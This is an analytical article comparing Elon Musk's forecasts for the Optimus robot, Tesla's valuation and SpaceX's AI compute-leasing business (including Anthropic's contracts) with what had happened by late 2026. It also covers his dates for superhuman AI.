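Musk announced the Optimus robot in August 2021 and expected a prototype in 2022. Tesla showed a working one that year. In April 2022 he hoped to start production in 2023, but that did not happen on any meaningful scale. heise online's *Optimus Bot* puts the number built in 2024 at a few dozen.

Musk's target for 2025 rose, then fell. In June 2024 he promised that a thousand to a couple of thousand robots would be working in Tesla's factories in 2025. In January 2025, according to Tangermann, he said that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 that year and that many would be "doing useful things". By March he was telling staff that the figure would be 5,000, and TrendForce reports that Tesla later cut it to 2,000.

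Tesla had finished close to 1,000 robots by the end of May, according to Digitimes, and then paused for a redesign. Electrek's *Tesla Optimus is in shambles as head of program exits, production delayed* reported around then that Milan Kovac, who ran the programme, was leaving and that the robot had yet to prove useful in Tesla's factories. Later in the year, Quartz cited The Information's finding that output was still in the "hundreds". By either count, Tesla fell about 90% short of its January target.

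Longport mentions an even larger original plan of 50,000 robots for 2026, but even 500 a week all year would come to only 26,000. Musk had also said that V3 would be ready to show in the first quarter. Tesla had still not unveiled it in September, when Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) published leaked pictures. Musk's prediction that mass production would start by the end of 2026 was more accurate. Tesla was using its high-volume line by then, though at a small fraction of its capacity.

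| When Musk said it | What he expected | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production in 2023 | Slipped; a few dozen robots built in 2024 |
| June 2024 | 1,000 or more robots working in Tesla's factories in 2025 | Missed; hundreds built, with little useful work reported |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026 | Slipped to late 2027 |
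| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Missed by about nine-tenths |
| Late 2025 | V3 ready to show in the first quarter of 2026 | Slipped; still not unveiled in September |
| Late 2025 | Mass production to begin by the end of 2026 | Early production under way at several hundred a week |
| January 2026 | Sales by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | 20,000 a week in a year or longer | Not yet due |
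| December 2026 | A useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due; much the same date as in October |

Musk wrote on X in July 2024 that he hoped for high production of Optimus for other companies in 2026. At Davos in January 2026, he said that Tesla would sell humanoid robots by the end of 2027, as Axios reported. Lambert's October headline that Tesla "pushes" deliveries to late 2027 is therefore right relative to the 2024 post, but the date had not changed since January. Musk repeated it at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

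Musk later promised less for that date, however. At Davos he talked about sales to the public, but by October he expected the first deliveries to go to companies, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. 易 reports that he told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. The Information's sources said that Tesla planned to lease the robots at first.

In November Musk said Optimus was 12 to 18 months away (November 2027 to May 2028) from doing household chores such as washing dishes and taking out the rubbish, and that heavy industry would come first. A household that expected to buy an Optimus in 2027 after hearing him at Davos would probably have to wait until at least 2028, although he never announced a delay.

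Apart from the prototype, Musk's dates for Optimus have mostly been too early, often by a year or more. The 2027 date could still be right. Tesla now has a production line, which it lacked when it missed the earlier targets, and in October Musk was unusually frank about what still had to be fixed. But meeting that date depends on solving problems with the robot's hands that Tesla has had since at least mid-2025.

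### The video promised in October

On the October call, Musk promised a video within a month or two that would show Optimus doing things nobody had programmed in advance. He said many humanoid demonstrations look impressive but only show scripted routines.

Tesla's own demonstrations have prompted similar doubts. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles at a Tesla event in Miami raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). To some viewers, the gesture looked like a person taking off a headset, which suggested that a human was controlling the robot remotely. A video of unscripted work, with no operator and no selection of the best takes, would be much better evidence of what the AI can do.

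The video had not appeared by 6 December. Musk's original promise gave him until about 21 December, but on 19 November he again said it might take another month or two, which extended the window to mid-January 2027.

*特斯拉股东大会预热视频首现Optimus机器人生产线* (奇闻风向标, 2026) describes a teaser for Tesla's shareholder meeting that shows the Optimus production line for the first time, with a robot's head sliding slowly into view. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026), published on 2 December, reports on "Groktimus", software that combines Tesla's vision technology with xAI's Grok and operates a computer in real time. Musk showed it playing a game. Software that can react to a moving screen may eventually help a robot, but playing a game doesn't test whether a robot can handle fragile objects or how quickly its fingers wear out.

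That weekend Tesla displayed an Optimus beside an ice rink at Battersea Power Station in London. Modern Robotics' *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (2026) says that the robot waved to visitors and that Tesla offered no British price, order page or delivery date. A wave is easy to script or control remotely, so the visit did not show how autonomous the robot was.

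### How far along the rivals were

The largest sellers of humanoid robots are Chinese. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint Research, which counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year up to then. The Chinese company AgiBot had 28.8 per cent of the quarter's shipments, or about 4,600 robots, and UBTECH, also Chinese, had risen to third place.

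Tesla may have been building about as many robots as AgiBot. At its August rate of 300 to 500 a week, it would have built 3,900 to 6,500 in a quarter, if it kept up that rate throughout. But AgiBot was shipping robots to customers, while Tesla was keeping its own. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where a clumsy robot can still be worth its price as an attraction, so the Chinese robots were not necessarily doing the work Musk has in mind.

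The American company Figure has published better evidence of factory work. In November 2025 it said that its robots had spent more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. The robots did one narrow job, but Tesla has published nothing comparable for Optimus.

Boston Dynamics, owned by the carmaker Hyundai, has worked on walking robots for decades. In January 2026 it presented a production version of its Atlas humanoid and said customers had already claimed all the units it would deliver that year. Musk says no competitor is close to Tesla, but Lambert thinks Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng are at least as far along and face the same problems with hands, durability and AI. Tesla is clearly ahead in planned volume. Hyundai aims to have a factory that can make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, while Tesla has already installed most of a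 line meant to make a million a year.

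## How much of Tesla's value rests on Optimus

Tesla planned to deliver its first Optimus robots to outside customers in late 2027, so the robot had no sales in September 2026. Investors nevertheless valued Tesla at about $1.4 trillion, roughly 370 times its annual profit. A carmaker with flat sales would normally be worth a small fraction of that. Most of the price rests on expectations for products Tesla has barely begun to sell, chiefly Optimus and the robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers.

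### How a forecast enters a share price

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits (strictly, on the cash it can eventually pay out). A dollar of profit in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because an investor could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and because the profit may never arrive. Investors therefore discount it. If P₁ is the profit they expect next year, P₂ the profit the year after, and r the yearly return they demand, the company is worth

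V = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² + P₃/(1 + r)³ + …

If investors require a return of 10 per cent a year, a reasonable figure for a risky company, $100 billion of profit expected in 2036 is worth about $39 billion now.

The probability investors assign to future profits matters as much as the discount. Suppose they see a one-in-five chance that Tesla will earn $100 billion from robots in 2036, and otherwise nothing. The expected profit is $20 billion, worth $7.7 billion today. If they come to believe the chance is two in five, that value doubles, even if Tesla has built no more robots. Beliefs about the 2030s therefore affect the share price today, and shareholders gain when other investors believe the chief executive's forecasts.

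At a discount rate of 10 per cent, delaying all the robot profits by one year cuts their present value by about 9 per cent.

### Musk's 80 per cent and $30 trillion

In September 2025, shortly after Tesla published its fourth master plan, Musk wrote on X that Optimus would eventually account for about 80 per cent of Tesla's value. Axios noted that cars then brought in about three-quarters of Tesla's revenue. Fred Lambert, editor of the electric-vehicle site Electrek, wrote that the robot "can't even serve popcorn".

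The claim is about Optimus's share of Tesla's value, so it could come true without making shareholders any richer. Optimus would make up 80 per cent of that value if it were worth four times as much as the rest of the company. If the rest were worth $95 billion, or 25 times Tesla's recent annual profit, Optimus would need to be worth $380 billion. Tesla would then be worth $475 billion, about a third of its market value in September 2026.

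Musk has claimed that a billion robots a year could bring in $30 trillion of revenue. That works out to $30,000 a robot, the price he guessed in 2025. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so customers would be spending the equivalent of a quarter of it on Tesla's robots. That is roughly what the world now invests each year in buildings, machinery, roads and other long-lasting assets, and about 270 times Tesla's current revenue. Making a billion robots a year would take a hundred factories of the size Tesla plans in Texas.

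If each robot lasted five years, five billion would be at work, more than one for every two people alive today. Musk would say that today's output is the wrong comparison, because the robots would make the economy grow. If it grew tenfold, as he predicts, $30 trillion would be only 2.5 per cent of output. This is a fair reply, but it makes the revenue forecast depend on the abundance forecast. The two forecasts conflict on price, because robots that build robots ought to become very cheap. At $3,000 each, a billion robots would bring in $3 trillion instead of $30 trillion.

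### Tesla's business in the third quarter of 2026

Musk spoke at the White House one day before the quarter ended, and Tesla published the results on 21 October. The main figures come from Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026), except for research spending, which comes from 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (2026).

| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
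| Revenue | $28.10 billion | $28.05 billion | −0.2% |
| Operating profit | $1.62 billion | $718 million | −56% |
| Net profit | $1.37 billion | $787 million | −43% |
| Research and development | $1.63 billion | $2.76 billion | +69% |
| Capital expenditure | $2.25 billion | $4.73 billion | +110% |

Cars accounted for $20.56 billion of the revenue, down 3 per cent. Sales of batteries and solar equipment fell 16 per cent to $2.88 billion, while services and other income rose by a third to $4.61 billion.

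Tesla blamed the fall in operating profit mainly on AI and research projects, higher stock-based pay, and lower income from regulatory credits, which it earns for making clean cars and sells to other carmakers. Research spending rose by about $1.1 billion, more than the $0.9 billion fall in operating profit. Gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what Tesla sold) rose by more than $400 million, even though income from credits fell by 73 per cent to $113 million.

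Tesla was earning more on what it sold, but its spending on products it hoped to sell later rose by even more. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) also links the lower profit to rising spending on AI and Optimus. But the research budget also pays for self-driving software and chips, so the increase in that budget can't be used to estimate what Optimus costs.

The company can afford this for some time. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the American securities regulator, shows $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, told investors that Tesla had also arranged to borrow up to $30 billion.

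Tesla was nevertheless spending less than it had planned. *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the filing lowered planned capital expenditure for 2026 from over $25 billion to over $20 billion. Third-quarter spending was more than double that of a year earlier but well below the $7.5 billion or more that analysts had expected. Tesla had spent $13 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend another $7 billion in the last quarter to reach the lower figure.

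Taneja attributed the cut to efficient use of capital and said that spending would rise over the next few years, partly to expand Optimus production. According to 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报：加码AI和机器人，汽车主业承压* (2026), Haris Khurshid, the chief investment officer of Karobaar Capital, said that lower spending was good news only if it did not reduce Tesla's future growth. He needed to know whether the spending had moved to a later quarter or the projects were well behind schedule. He is right to ask, because Tesla's valuation depends on its projects. Saving $5 billion adds about a third of one per cent to Tesla's market value, but a year's delay to the robots could reduce it by far more.

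### How many robots a year would justify the price

Tesla's shares closed at $357.45 on 28 September, the last close before Musk spoke, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Stock Price Falls* (Prior, 2026). At that price, the 3.953 billion shares listed in the quarterly report for mid-October give Tesla a market value of $1.413 trillion.

In the four quarters to June 2026, the latest results investors had on 29 September, Tesla reported net profits of $1,373 million, $840 million, $477 million and $1,114 million, or $3.8 billion in all. This total slightly overstates what the operating business earned. Tesla's operating margin in the second quarter was 1.4 per cent, or about $400 million, so most of that quarter's net profit must have come from elsewhere, such as interest and investments.

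To turn the gap between price and profit into a number of robots, the example needs some assumptions:

1. The existing business is worth 25 times its annual profit, which is generous for a carmaker. That makes $95 billion and leaves $1.318 trillion to explain.
2. Optimus fills the whole gap, and robotaxis add nothing.
3. Once the robot business is mature, investors will pay 25 times its annual profit too.
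4. Tesla sells each robot for $30,000 and keeps $5,000 after tax.
5. Shareholders want 10 per cent a year, and Tesla pays no dividends and issues no new shares while they wait.
6. Cash and debt roughly cancel out, and the cost of building the factories is ignored.

If the robot business existed today, it would have to earn $52.7 billion a year ($1.318 trillion divided by 25). At a profit of $5,000 per robot, that is 10.5 million robots a year. But the business does not exist today, and investors want a return for waiting. At a return of 10% a year, it would have to be worth $3.42 trillion by 2036 ($1.318 trillion × 1.1¹⁰). It would then have to earn $137 billion a year, from about 27 million robots.

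| Profit per robot after tax | Robots a year if the business were mature today | Robots a year if it matures in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 53 million | 137 million |
| $5,000 | 10.5 million | 27 million |
| $10,000 | 5.3 million | 14 million |

Twenty-seven million robots a year is about two and a half times what Tesla plans for Fremont and Texas together. Tesla was building several hundred a week in August, so it would have to double output a little over ten times in ten years. It came fairly close to that rate with cars, raising deliveries about 500-fold between 2012 and 2022, from roughly 2,650 to 1.3 million. Growth of this kind is therefore possible, but investors can justify the share price only if they think it is likely, or think that something even larger might happen.

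The profit of $5,000 per robot is harder to defend. It is 17 per cent of the price, while Tesla's net profit in the third quarter was less than 3 per cent of revenue. At that margin a $30,000 robot would earn about $840, and Tesla would have to sell more than 160 million a year. Taneja said in October that the cost of Optimus was approaching the level Tesla had discussed for the finished Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi, but that the design was still changing and it was too early to say whether the robot would meet its cost target. Musk said in 2024 that the Cybercab would sell for less than $30,000. If Optimus costs almost that much to build, Tesla would have to charge more than $30,000 or cut the cost substantially to make $5,000 on each robot.

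Tesla could well charge more. A robot leased at $5 an hour for 16 hours a day would bring in about $29,000 a year, nearly its purchase price, and would still be much cheaper than an American worker. Tesla would then need far fewer robots. But such profits depend on the robots' hands lasting for years and on rivals being unable to offer the same work for $2 an hour.

Tesla's current profit is low partly because it spends so much on future products, so the first assumption may look unfair. But even if Tesla stopped all research and kept the money, the gap would be more than $1 trillion. At the third-quarter rate, the savings would add about $11 billion a year before tax, and at 25 times profit the existing business would be worth about $370 billion.

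Robotaxis could fill part of the gap, and they are further along than Optimus. Tesla's Cybercabs began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September, and its Full Self-Driving software, which still requires the driver to pay attention, had 1.74 million subscriptions at the end of the month, up 67 per cent in a year. If robotaxis and the software account for half the gap, Optimus needs to reach only 14 million robots a year by 2036. But this assumes the robot business is certain to succeed. If investors think it has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and would be worth nothing if it failed, it has to be twice as big when it does succeed, which brings the number back to 27 million.

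Under the same assumptions, if robots fill the whole gap, a one-year delay would cut Tesla's value by about $120 billion, more than thirty times its recent annual profit. If investors raised their estimate of the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent, that would add about $26 billion.

A shortage of chips could delay Optimus. On Tesla's July earnings call, Musk said that Optimus could not scale up without Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are planning, because there would be too few AI chips. He aims to make useful chips in volume there in about the third quarter of 2028. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects volume production around the middle of 2030, according to Prior. If Musk is right that Optimus needs the factory and SemiAnalysis is right about the date, the large robot profits would start nearly two years later than he hopes and be worth about a sixth less today.

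### What analysts put in their valuations

On 29 September, Prior reported two banks' price targets for Tesla shares. Cantor Fitzgerald recommended buying the shares, with a target of $485. JPMorgan was neutral and had just cut its target from $445 to $415. These targets imply values of about $1.92 trillion and $1.64 trillion respectively for the whole company, with no separate figure for Optimus.

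JPMorgan's valuation is the more informative of the two because the bank is cautious and still valued Tesla at about 430 times its annual profit, 16 per cent above the market price. Even if Tesla's existing business, with no research spending, is worth $370 billion, that is only $94 a share, so more than $300 of the bank's $415 depends on growth that has not happened yet. Cars and batteries could provide some of that growth, but Tesla would have to sell an enormous amount of either to account for it all.

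JPMorgan cut its Tesla price target by $30 a share because of weak car deliveries in China and the United States, as well as costs, incentives and interest rates. This lowered its estimate of Tesla's value by almost $120 billion. Tesla publishes deliveries every quarter, but Optimus has no sales, so car figures can change a valuation that rests mostly on other products.

CBT News attributed more of the price to robots and AI. Its report on Tesla's results a year earlier, *Tesla posts record Q3 revenue*, said the company's $1.45 trillion valuation largely reflected confidence in Musk's push into both. Khurshid said Tesla's future valuation is closely tied to Optimus and the robotaxi business, but he didn't say how much depends on each.

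Ark Invest, one of Tesla's most enthusiastic investors, said in 2025 that robotaxis alone could make up 90 per cent of Tesla's enterprise value (roughly, its shares plus its debts, minus its cash) by 2029. That would leave at most 10 per cent for Optimus, cars and batteries combined. A few days later, Musk said Optimus would "eventually" make up 80 per cent of Tesla's value. Both forecasts could be right only if robotaxis dominate in 2029 and robots overtake them afterwards, which is possible because Musk gave no date.

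An investor can therefore think Tesla is undervalued and still expect almost nothing from Optimus this decade. The high price shows that investors expect some large new business, but not which one. Optimus could account for most of the gap or very little of it.

### What the shares did after the White House remarks

The American stock market fell slightly on 29 September, with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index down 0.09 per cent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026) attributes the fall to weak economic figures and warnings about AI safety, including one in a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus. The article doesn't mention Musk or Tesla.

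Tesla's shares fell 0.9 per cent over three trading days that included the briefing, from $357.45 on 28 September to $354.11 on 1 October. Moves of that size are normal for Tesla. The shares had already lost about 21 per cent since the start of the year, the worst performance among the seven big American technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven, even though Optimus production had risen over the same period.

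The remarks were unlikely to move Tesla's share price much. Musk had been predicting that robots would bring abundance since at least 2022, when he presented the Optimus prototype, and he gave no new date, order or production figure on the driveway. Investors who believed him had already bought. A forecast repeated for years can support a share price without moving it on any particular day, so the flat reaction is weak evidence about how much the forecast is worth to Tesla.

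*Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Price Up 4.7%* (Rich, 2026) reports that the shares jumped 4.7 per cent to $370.59 on 2 October. By the following Monday they had gained about 6.5 per cent, or $90 billion, since the close on 1 October, according to *TESLA* (2026), a German market commentary. For comparison, it puts the value of the whole of Ferrari at €55 billion.

The reports that explained the rise attributed it to strong deliveries, not to anything involving the White House. MarketWatch's *Tesla sold a lot more EVs than Wall Street expected* (2026) says that Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in the quarter, when analysts had expected about 461,000. Fox Business' *Tesla posts stronger-than-expected quarterly deliveries* (2026) credits strong sales in Europe. At Tesla's average automotive revenue of about $42,000 a car, the extra deliveries were worth about $1 billion in sales, but the company's value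 rose by $65 billion on the first day. Investors may have taken the deliveries as a sign that the car business could keep funding the robots and robotaxis.

Tesla's shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October, just before the company published its results, and fell more than 3 per cent in after-hours trading. By then Musk had also called a merger with SpaceX a good idea, which gave investors another reason to trade the shares and makes any lasting effect of his September remarks still harder to isolate.

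## xAI inside SpaceX: models, data centres and the customers who pay

When Musk made his forecast about AI and robots at the White House, Optimus had no sales, but his AI business already had paying customers. The SpaceX AI segment, which includes xAI's business, took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier. About two-thirds of the 2026 revenue came from Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude competes with Musk's Grok.

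On 29 September, the latest results available to investors were for the second quarter. They showed AI revenue of $2.56 billion and an operating loss of about $1.3 billion. Three weeks after the briefing, SpaceX reported its AI segment's first operating profit, $431 million.

### Grok, Cursor and rented computers

Consumers pay for Grok by subscription, and businesses pay to connect their own software to it. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) called Grok 4.5, released in July, its most powerful model yet. The segment also includes the social network X, which sells subscriptions and advertising.

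SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a program that uses AI to write and edit code on a programmer's instructions. According to 张's *IPO前夜，SpaceX CFO详解“五位一体超级闭环”*, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Brett Johnsen, said before the company's share sale that more than half of the Fortune 500 used Cursor. Johnsen also said that a few weeks of extra training on SpaceX's computers had noticeably improved Cursor's own model.

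Most of the money, however, comes from compute leasing, or renting out the computing power of SpaceX's data centres. Anthropic uses the Colossus sites around Memphis, Tennessee. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google pays about $920 million a month. ICT Business also lists the start-up Reflection AI as a tenant.

SpaceX does not publish separate revenue for Grok, Cursor or leasing, but its filing contains enough information to set limits on those figures. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) splits the segment's revenue into $7.022 billion from "solutions and infrastructure" and $538 million from advertising. One tenant, which SpaceX called only "Customer B", supplied 34.5 per cent of the whole company's revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported on 29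 October, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Customer B is Anthropic.

| Source of revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Share of segment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rent | about $5.03 billion | 67% |
| Google and other tenants, Cursor, Grok, X subscriptions | about $1.99 billion | 26% |
| Advertising | $0.54 billion | 7% |

Google cannot have paid its full fee for the whole quarter, because three months at $920 million would be $2.76 billion, more than everything in the second row. *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* (杨, 2026) reports that only two customers each supplied more than a tenth of SpaceX's revenue, and the second appears to be the federal government, so Google probably paid less than $1.46 billion. Grok and Cursor together therefore brought in less than $2 billion, perhaps much less.

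*SpaceX“神秘大客户”揭晓* (黄, 2026) reports that solutions and infrastructure had earned only $359 million a year earlier. Three-quarters of the growth since then comes from Anthropic, which became a customer in May 2026.

### Where Grok stands

Lange (2026) writes in *SpaceX Built an AI Business. Its Best Customers Are Grok's Competitors* that Grok "trails the leaders". He cites a marketing firm's ranking of seven major assistants by web visits in May 2026. Grok was fifth, behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, and its share was shrinking.

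Visits measure popularity, which is only loosely related to how good a model is. The ranking also predates Grok 4.5 and would not count people who use Grok inside the X app. SpaceX's own description of Grok 4.5 compares it only with earlier Groks, so it doesn't show how the model would do against Claude or ChatGPT on an independent test.

Musk said he expected "maybe 10% of our compute" to go to training Grok. That may be plenty, since the total is very large, and the figure leaves out the computing power needed to answer Grok's users. Still, SpaceX is renting chips to companies whose models compete with Grok, and a company that expected its own model to overtake theirs soon would have good reason to keep more of its chips.

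### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies then enlarged the deal several times. In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic put the total at up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The monthly payment would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

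Anthropic is not bound to pay most of this, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter comparison of the two companies' filings, calculates that Anthropic could end the first agreement by early April and the second by the end of May. At $3.1 billion a month from December, Anthropic's firm commitment from that month on is between $12 billion and $19 billion, depending on how the payments are divided between the two agreements.

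In May, the securities regulator's staff asked SpaceX why it had not filed its contract with Anthropic, since American companies must publish contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX's lawyers answered that the 90-day exit clause was inconsistent with such dependence, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because AI companies were short of computing power. A few days earlier, Musk had written on X that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

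This answer is convincing if Anthropic leaves for a cheaper provider. Anthropic already has contracts with others, including Nscale and Lambda, and another AI company might want to take its place in Memphis. But Anthropic might also leave because demand for AI has disappointed. The other likely customers would then be cutting back too, which would make it harder for SpaceX to replace Anthropic.

### Spending against revenue

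The segment's capital expenditure, on data centres and other long-term assets, was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, out of $19.6 billion for all of SpaceX. That was about $2.20 for every dollar of the segment's revenue, and more than the $12.7 billion that Tunguz gives for all of 2025.

| Third quarter of 2026 | SpaceX AI segment | Connectivity (mostly Starlink) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.56 billion | $5.25 billion |
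| Operating profit | $0.43 billion | $2.37 billion |
| Profit per dollar of revenue | 6 cents | 45 cents |

The AI segment now has more revenue than Connectivity, but Connectivity earns more than five times as much profit. That profit would pay for only about a seventh of the AI segment's capital expenditure.

A company can report a profit while spending far more than it takes in because accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years it is used. If the $16.4 billion of assets last five years on average, they will add about $820 million to costs in each of the next 20 quarters, nearly twice the segment's third-quarter profit. The segment will lose money again if it keeps building at this rate and its revenue stops growing.

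So far the segment's revenue has risen by more than its costs. The operating loss was $2.47 billion in the first quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026), and about half that in the second. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.0 billion and the operating result improved by $1.7 billion, or about a third of the extra revenue. At their full fees, Anthropic and Google would together pay $4.0 billion a month, or $12 billion a quarter, which is 1.6 times the whole segment's third-quarter revenue.

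SpaceX's managers say that new spending on computing power pays for itself in less than a year. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* estimates that SpaceX could recoup the cost in under a month, based on a draft of the prospectus that the research firm PitchBook reviewed. SpaceX had built the first two clusters at Colossus II for $2.7 million a megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure looks too low to include the chips, which normally cost tens of millions of dollars a megawatt.

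The managers' claim is easier to believe. SpaceX said in June that Anthropic's contract covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost $9.8 billion, or about eight months of the original rent, ignoring electricity and staff costs. Anthropic should have paid that much by the spring of 2027, when it could leave. Its departure would be a bigger risk for the capacity that SpaceX was still adding in late 2026, because some of it will have earned only four to six months' rent by then.

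SpaceX used $16 billion of cash in the second quarter, on revenue of $7.8 billion (Peers, *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*). Fortune (2026) puts its reserves at $100 billion, plus $25 billion from a bond sale, enough for nearly two years at that rate. But analysts expect the rate to rise. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) cites forecasts that capital expenditure will grow from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and that debt will grow to $350 billion in 2029.

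### Why a landlord gains from the forecast

Musk gains when rival AI companies succeed, because SpaceX rents computers to them. Investors who believe that superintelligence is close put money into companies such as Anthropic, which then spend part of it on SpaceX's computers. Musk's forecast on the White House driveway could therefore help his business without any mention of Grok. If SpaceX earned its AI revenue from Grok instead, general enthusiasm about superintelligence would help his rivals as much as it helped him.

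When Anthropic signed its first deal in May, Ben Thompson argued in his technology newsletter, Stratechery, that Musk should "double down on serving other companies".

Lange's point that a landlord collects rent whichever tenant wins is only partly true of SpaceX so far, because so much of its rent comes from Anthropic. If OpenAI drove Anthropic out of business, SpaceX would need to rent to OpenAI or somebody else instead.

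SpaceX would also suffer if all the customers renting its data centres earned less than expected. Musk warned on X in the autumn that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies with no substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He was contrasting SpaceX, which has Starlink and its rockets, with the roughly 200 smaller firms that rent out AI computing power, most of which he expected to fail or merge. The contrast is fair, and SpaceX might pick up some of their customers. But the lenders' reluctance suggests that they do not share Musk's confidence that AI data centres will soon produce almost unlimited wealth.

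### Moffett's argument and the reply

Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, thinks the AI boom ultimately needs companies outside the technology sector to pay for AI. He said so in an interview with Thompson on 22 October, EconoTimes reports.

Anthropic pays rent to SpaceX, and SpaceX buys chips from Nvidia, but these payments only move money within one industry. Some of that money comes from investors, who will want it back. Unless hospitals, banks, factories and households eventually pay enough for AI to cover everyone's costs, someone in the chain will lose money. SpaceX's filing does not show how close these customers are to paying that much, because it gives neither its customers' industries nor how much of its revenue comes from outside technology.

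The research firm Gartner estimates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030 to cover their costs, but that AI will bring in at most $3.6 trillion, according to EconoTimes.

Optimists can answer that outside customers already exist. Most Fortune 500 companies are not technology companies, so if Johnsen is right about Cursor, many businesses outside the technology industry are paying for AI. Thompson, summarising Anthropic's prospectus in Stratechery, calls the company's core business "very profitable", though he adds that competition may erode the profits. And if machines pay for themselves within a year, SpaceX doesn't need to predict demand in 2030.

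Musk's own forecast is the most ambitious answer. If AI can do nearly all mental work, every employer is a potential customer, and Gartner's revenue estimate is far too low. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, he has set SpaceX a target of $1 trillion in annual revenue by 2030. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $58 billion a year, so revenue would have to roughly double every year for four years. The full fees from Anthropic and Google, $48 billion a year, would supply less than 5 per cent of the target, so Musk would also need a great many of the customers Moffett is asking about.

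SpaceX's investors could well lose money even if Musk is right about AI. *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫*, by 龙, quotes Thompson as saying that he believes in AI but worries about whether the money will last until it pays off. He compares the boom to railway building in the nineteenth century. Companies took out short-term loans to build lines that needed decades to earn back their cost, and the money ran out. Many investors were ruined, but the railways served the economy for the next hundred years.

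Overbuilding could bring abundance closer, because data centres with no tenants would have to cut their prices, which would make AI cheaper. Musk said at Davos that the cost of AI was already "plummeting" (PPC Land, 2026). But if a tenant's prices halve, it has to sell twice as much AI to pay SpaceX the same rent.

### Musk's dates for AI smarter than any human

The value of a data centre depends heavily on when demand arrives. A chip bought in 2026 may be nearly worthless by 2032, so SpaceX's spending makes much more sense if transformative AI comes in 2027 than in 2037. Musk has predicted several dates, some for AI in general and some for his own companies. He often uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he typically means something smarter than the smartest human, as Molla (2026) explains in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*. Many researchers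 reserve the term for AI that matches people across most tasks.

| When Musk said it | What he expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | AGI within two years | Missed; the two years ended in April 2026 |
| October 2025 | A 10 per cent chance that Grok 5 would be the first AGI | Grok 5 was still in training in May 2026 |
| December 2025 | xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026 | Not reached, with under a month left |
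| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | First date weeks away; second not yet due |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031 | Not yet due |

The last of these comes closest to a date for superintelligence. It also fits what Musk told The Economist in July, that humans would probably not be in control in ten years.

Musk's dates for AI have slipped less than his dates for Optimus. In April 2024 he predicted AI smarter than any human by April 2026. In January 2026 he moved the date to December 2026, or December 2027 at the latest, so his main estimate had slipped by only about eight months. If such AI does arrive in 2027, he will have been wrong by about a year on one of the largest changes in history, but closer than most people.

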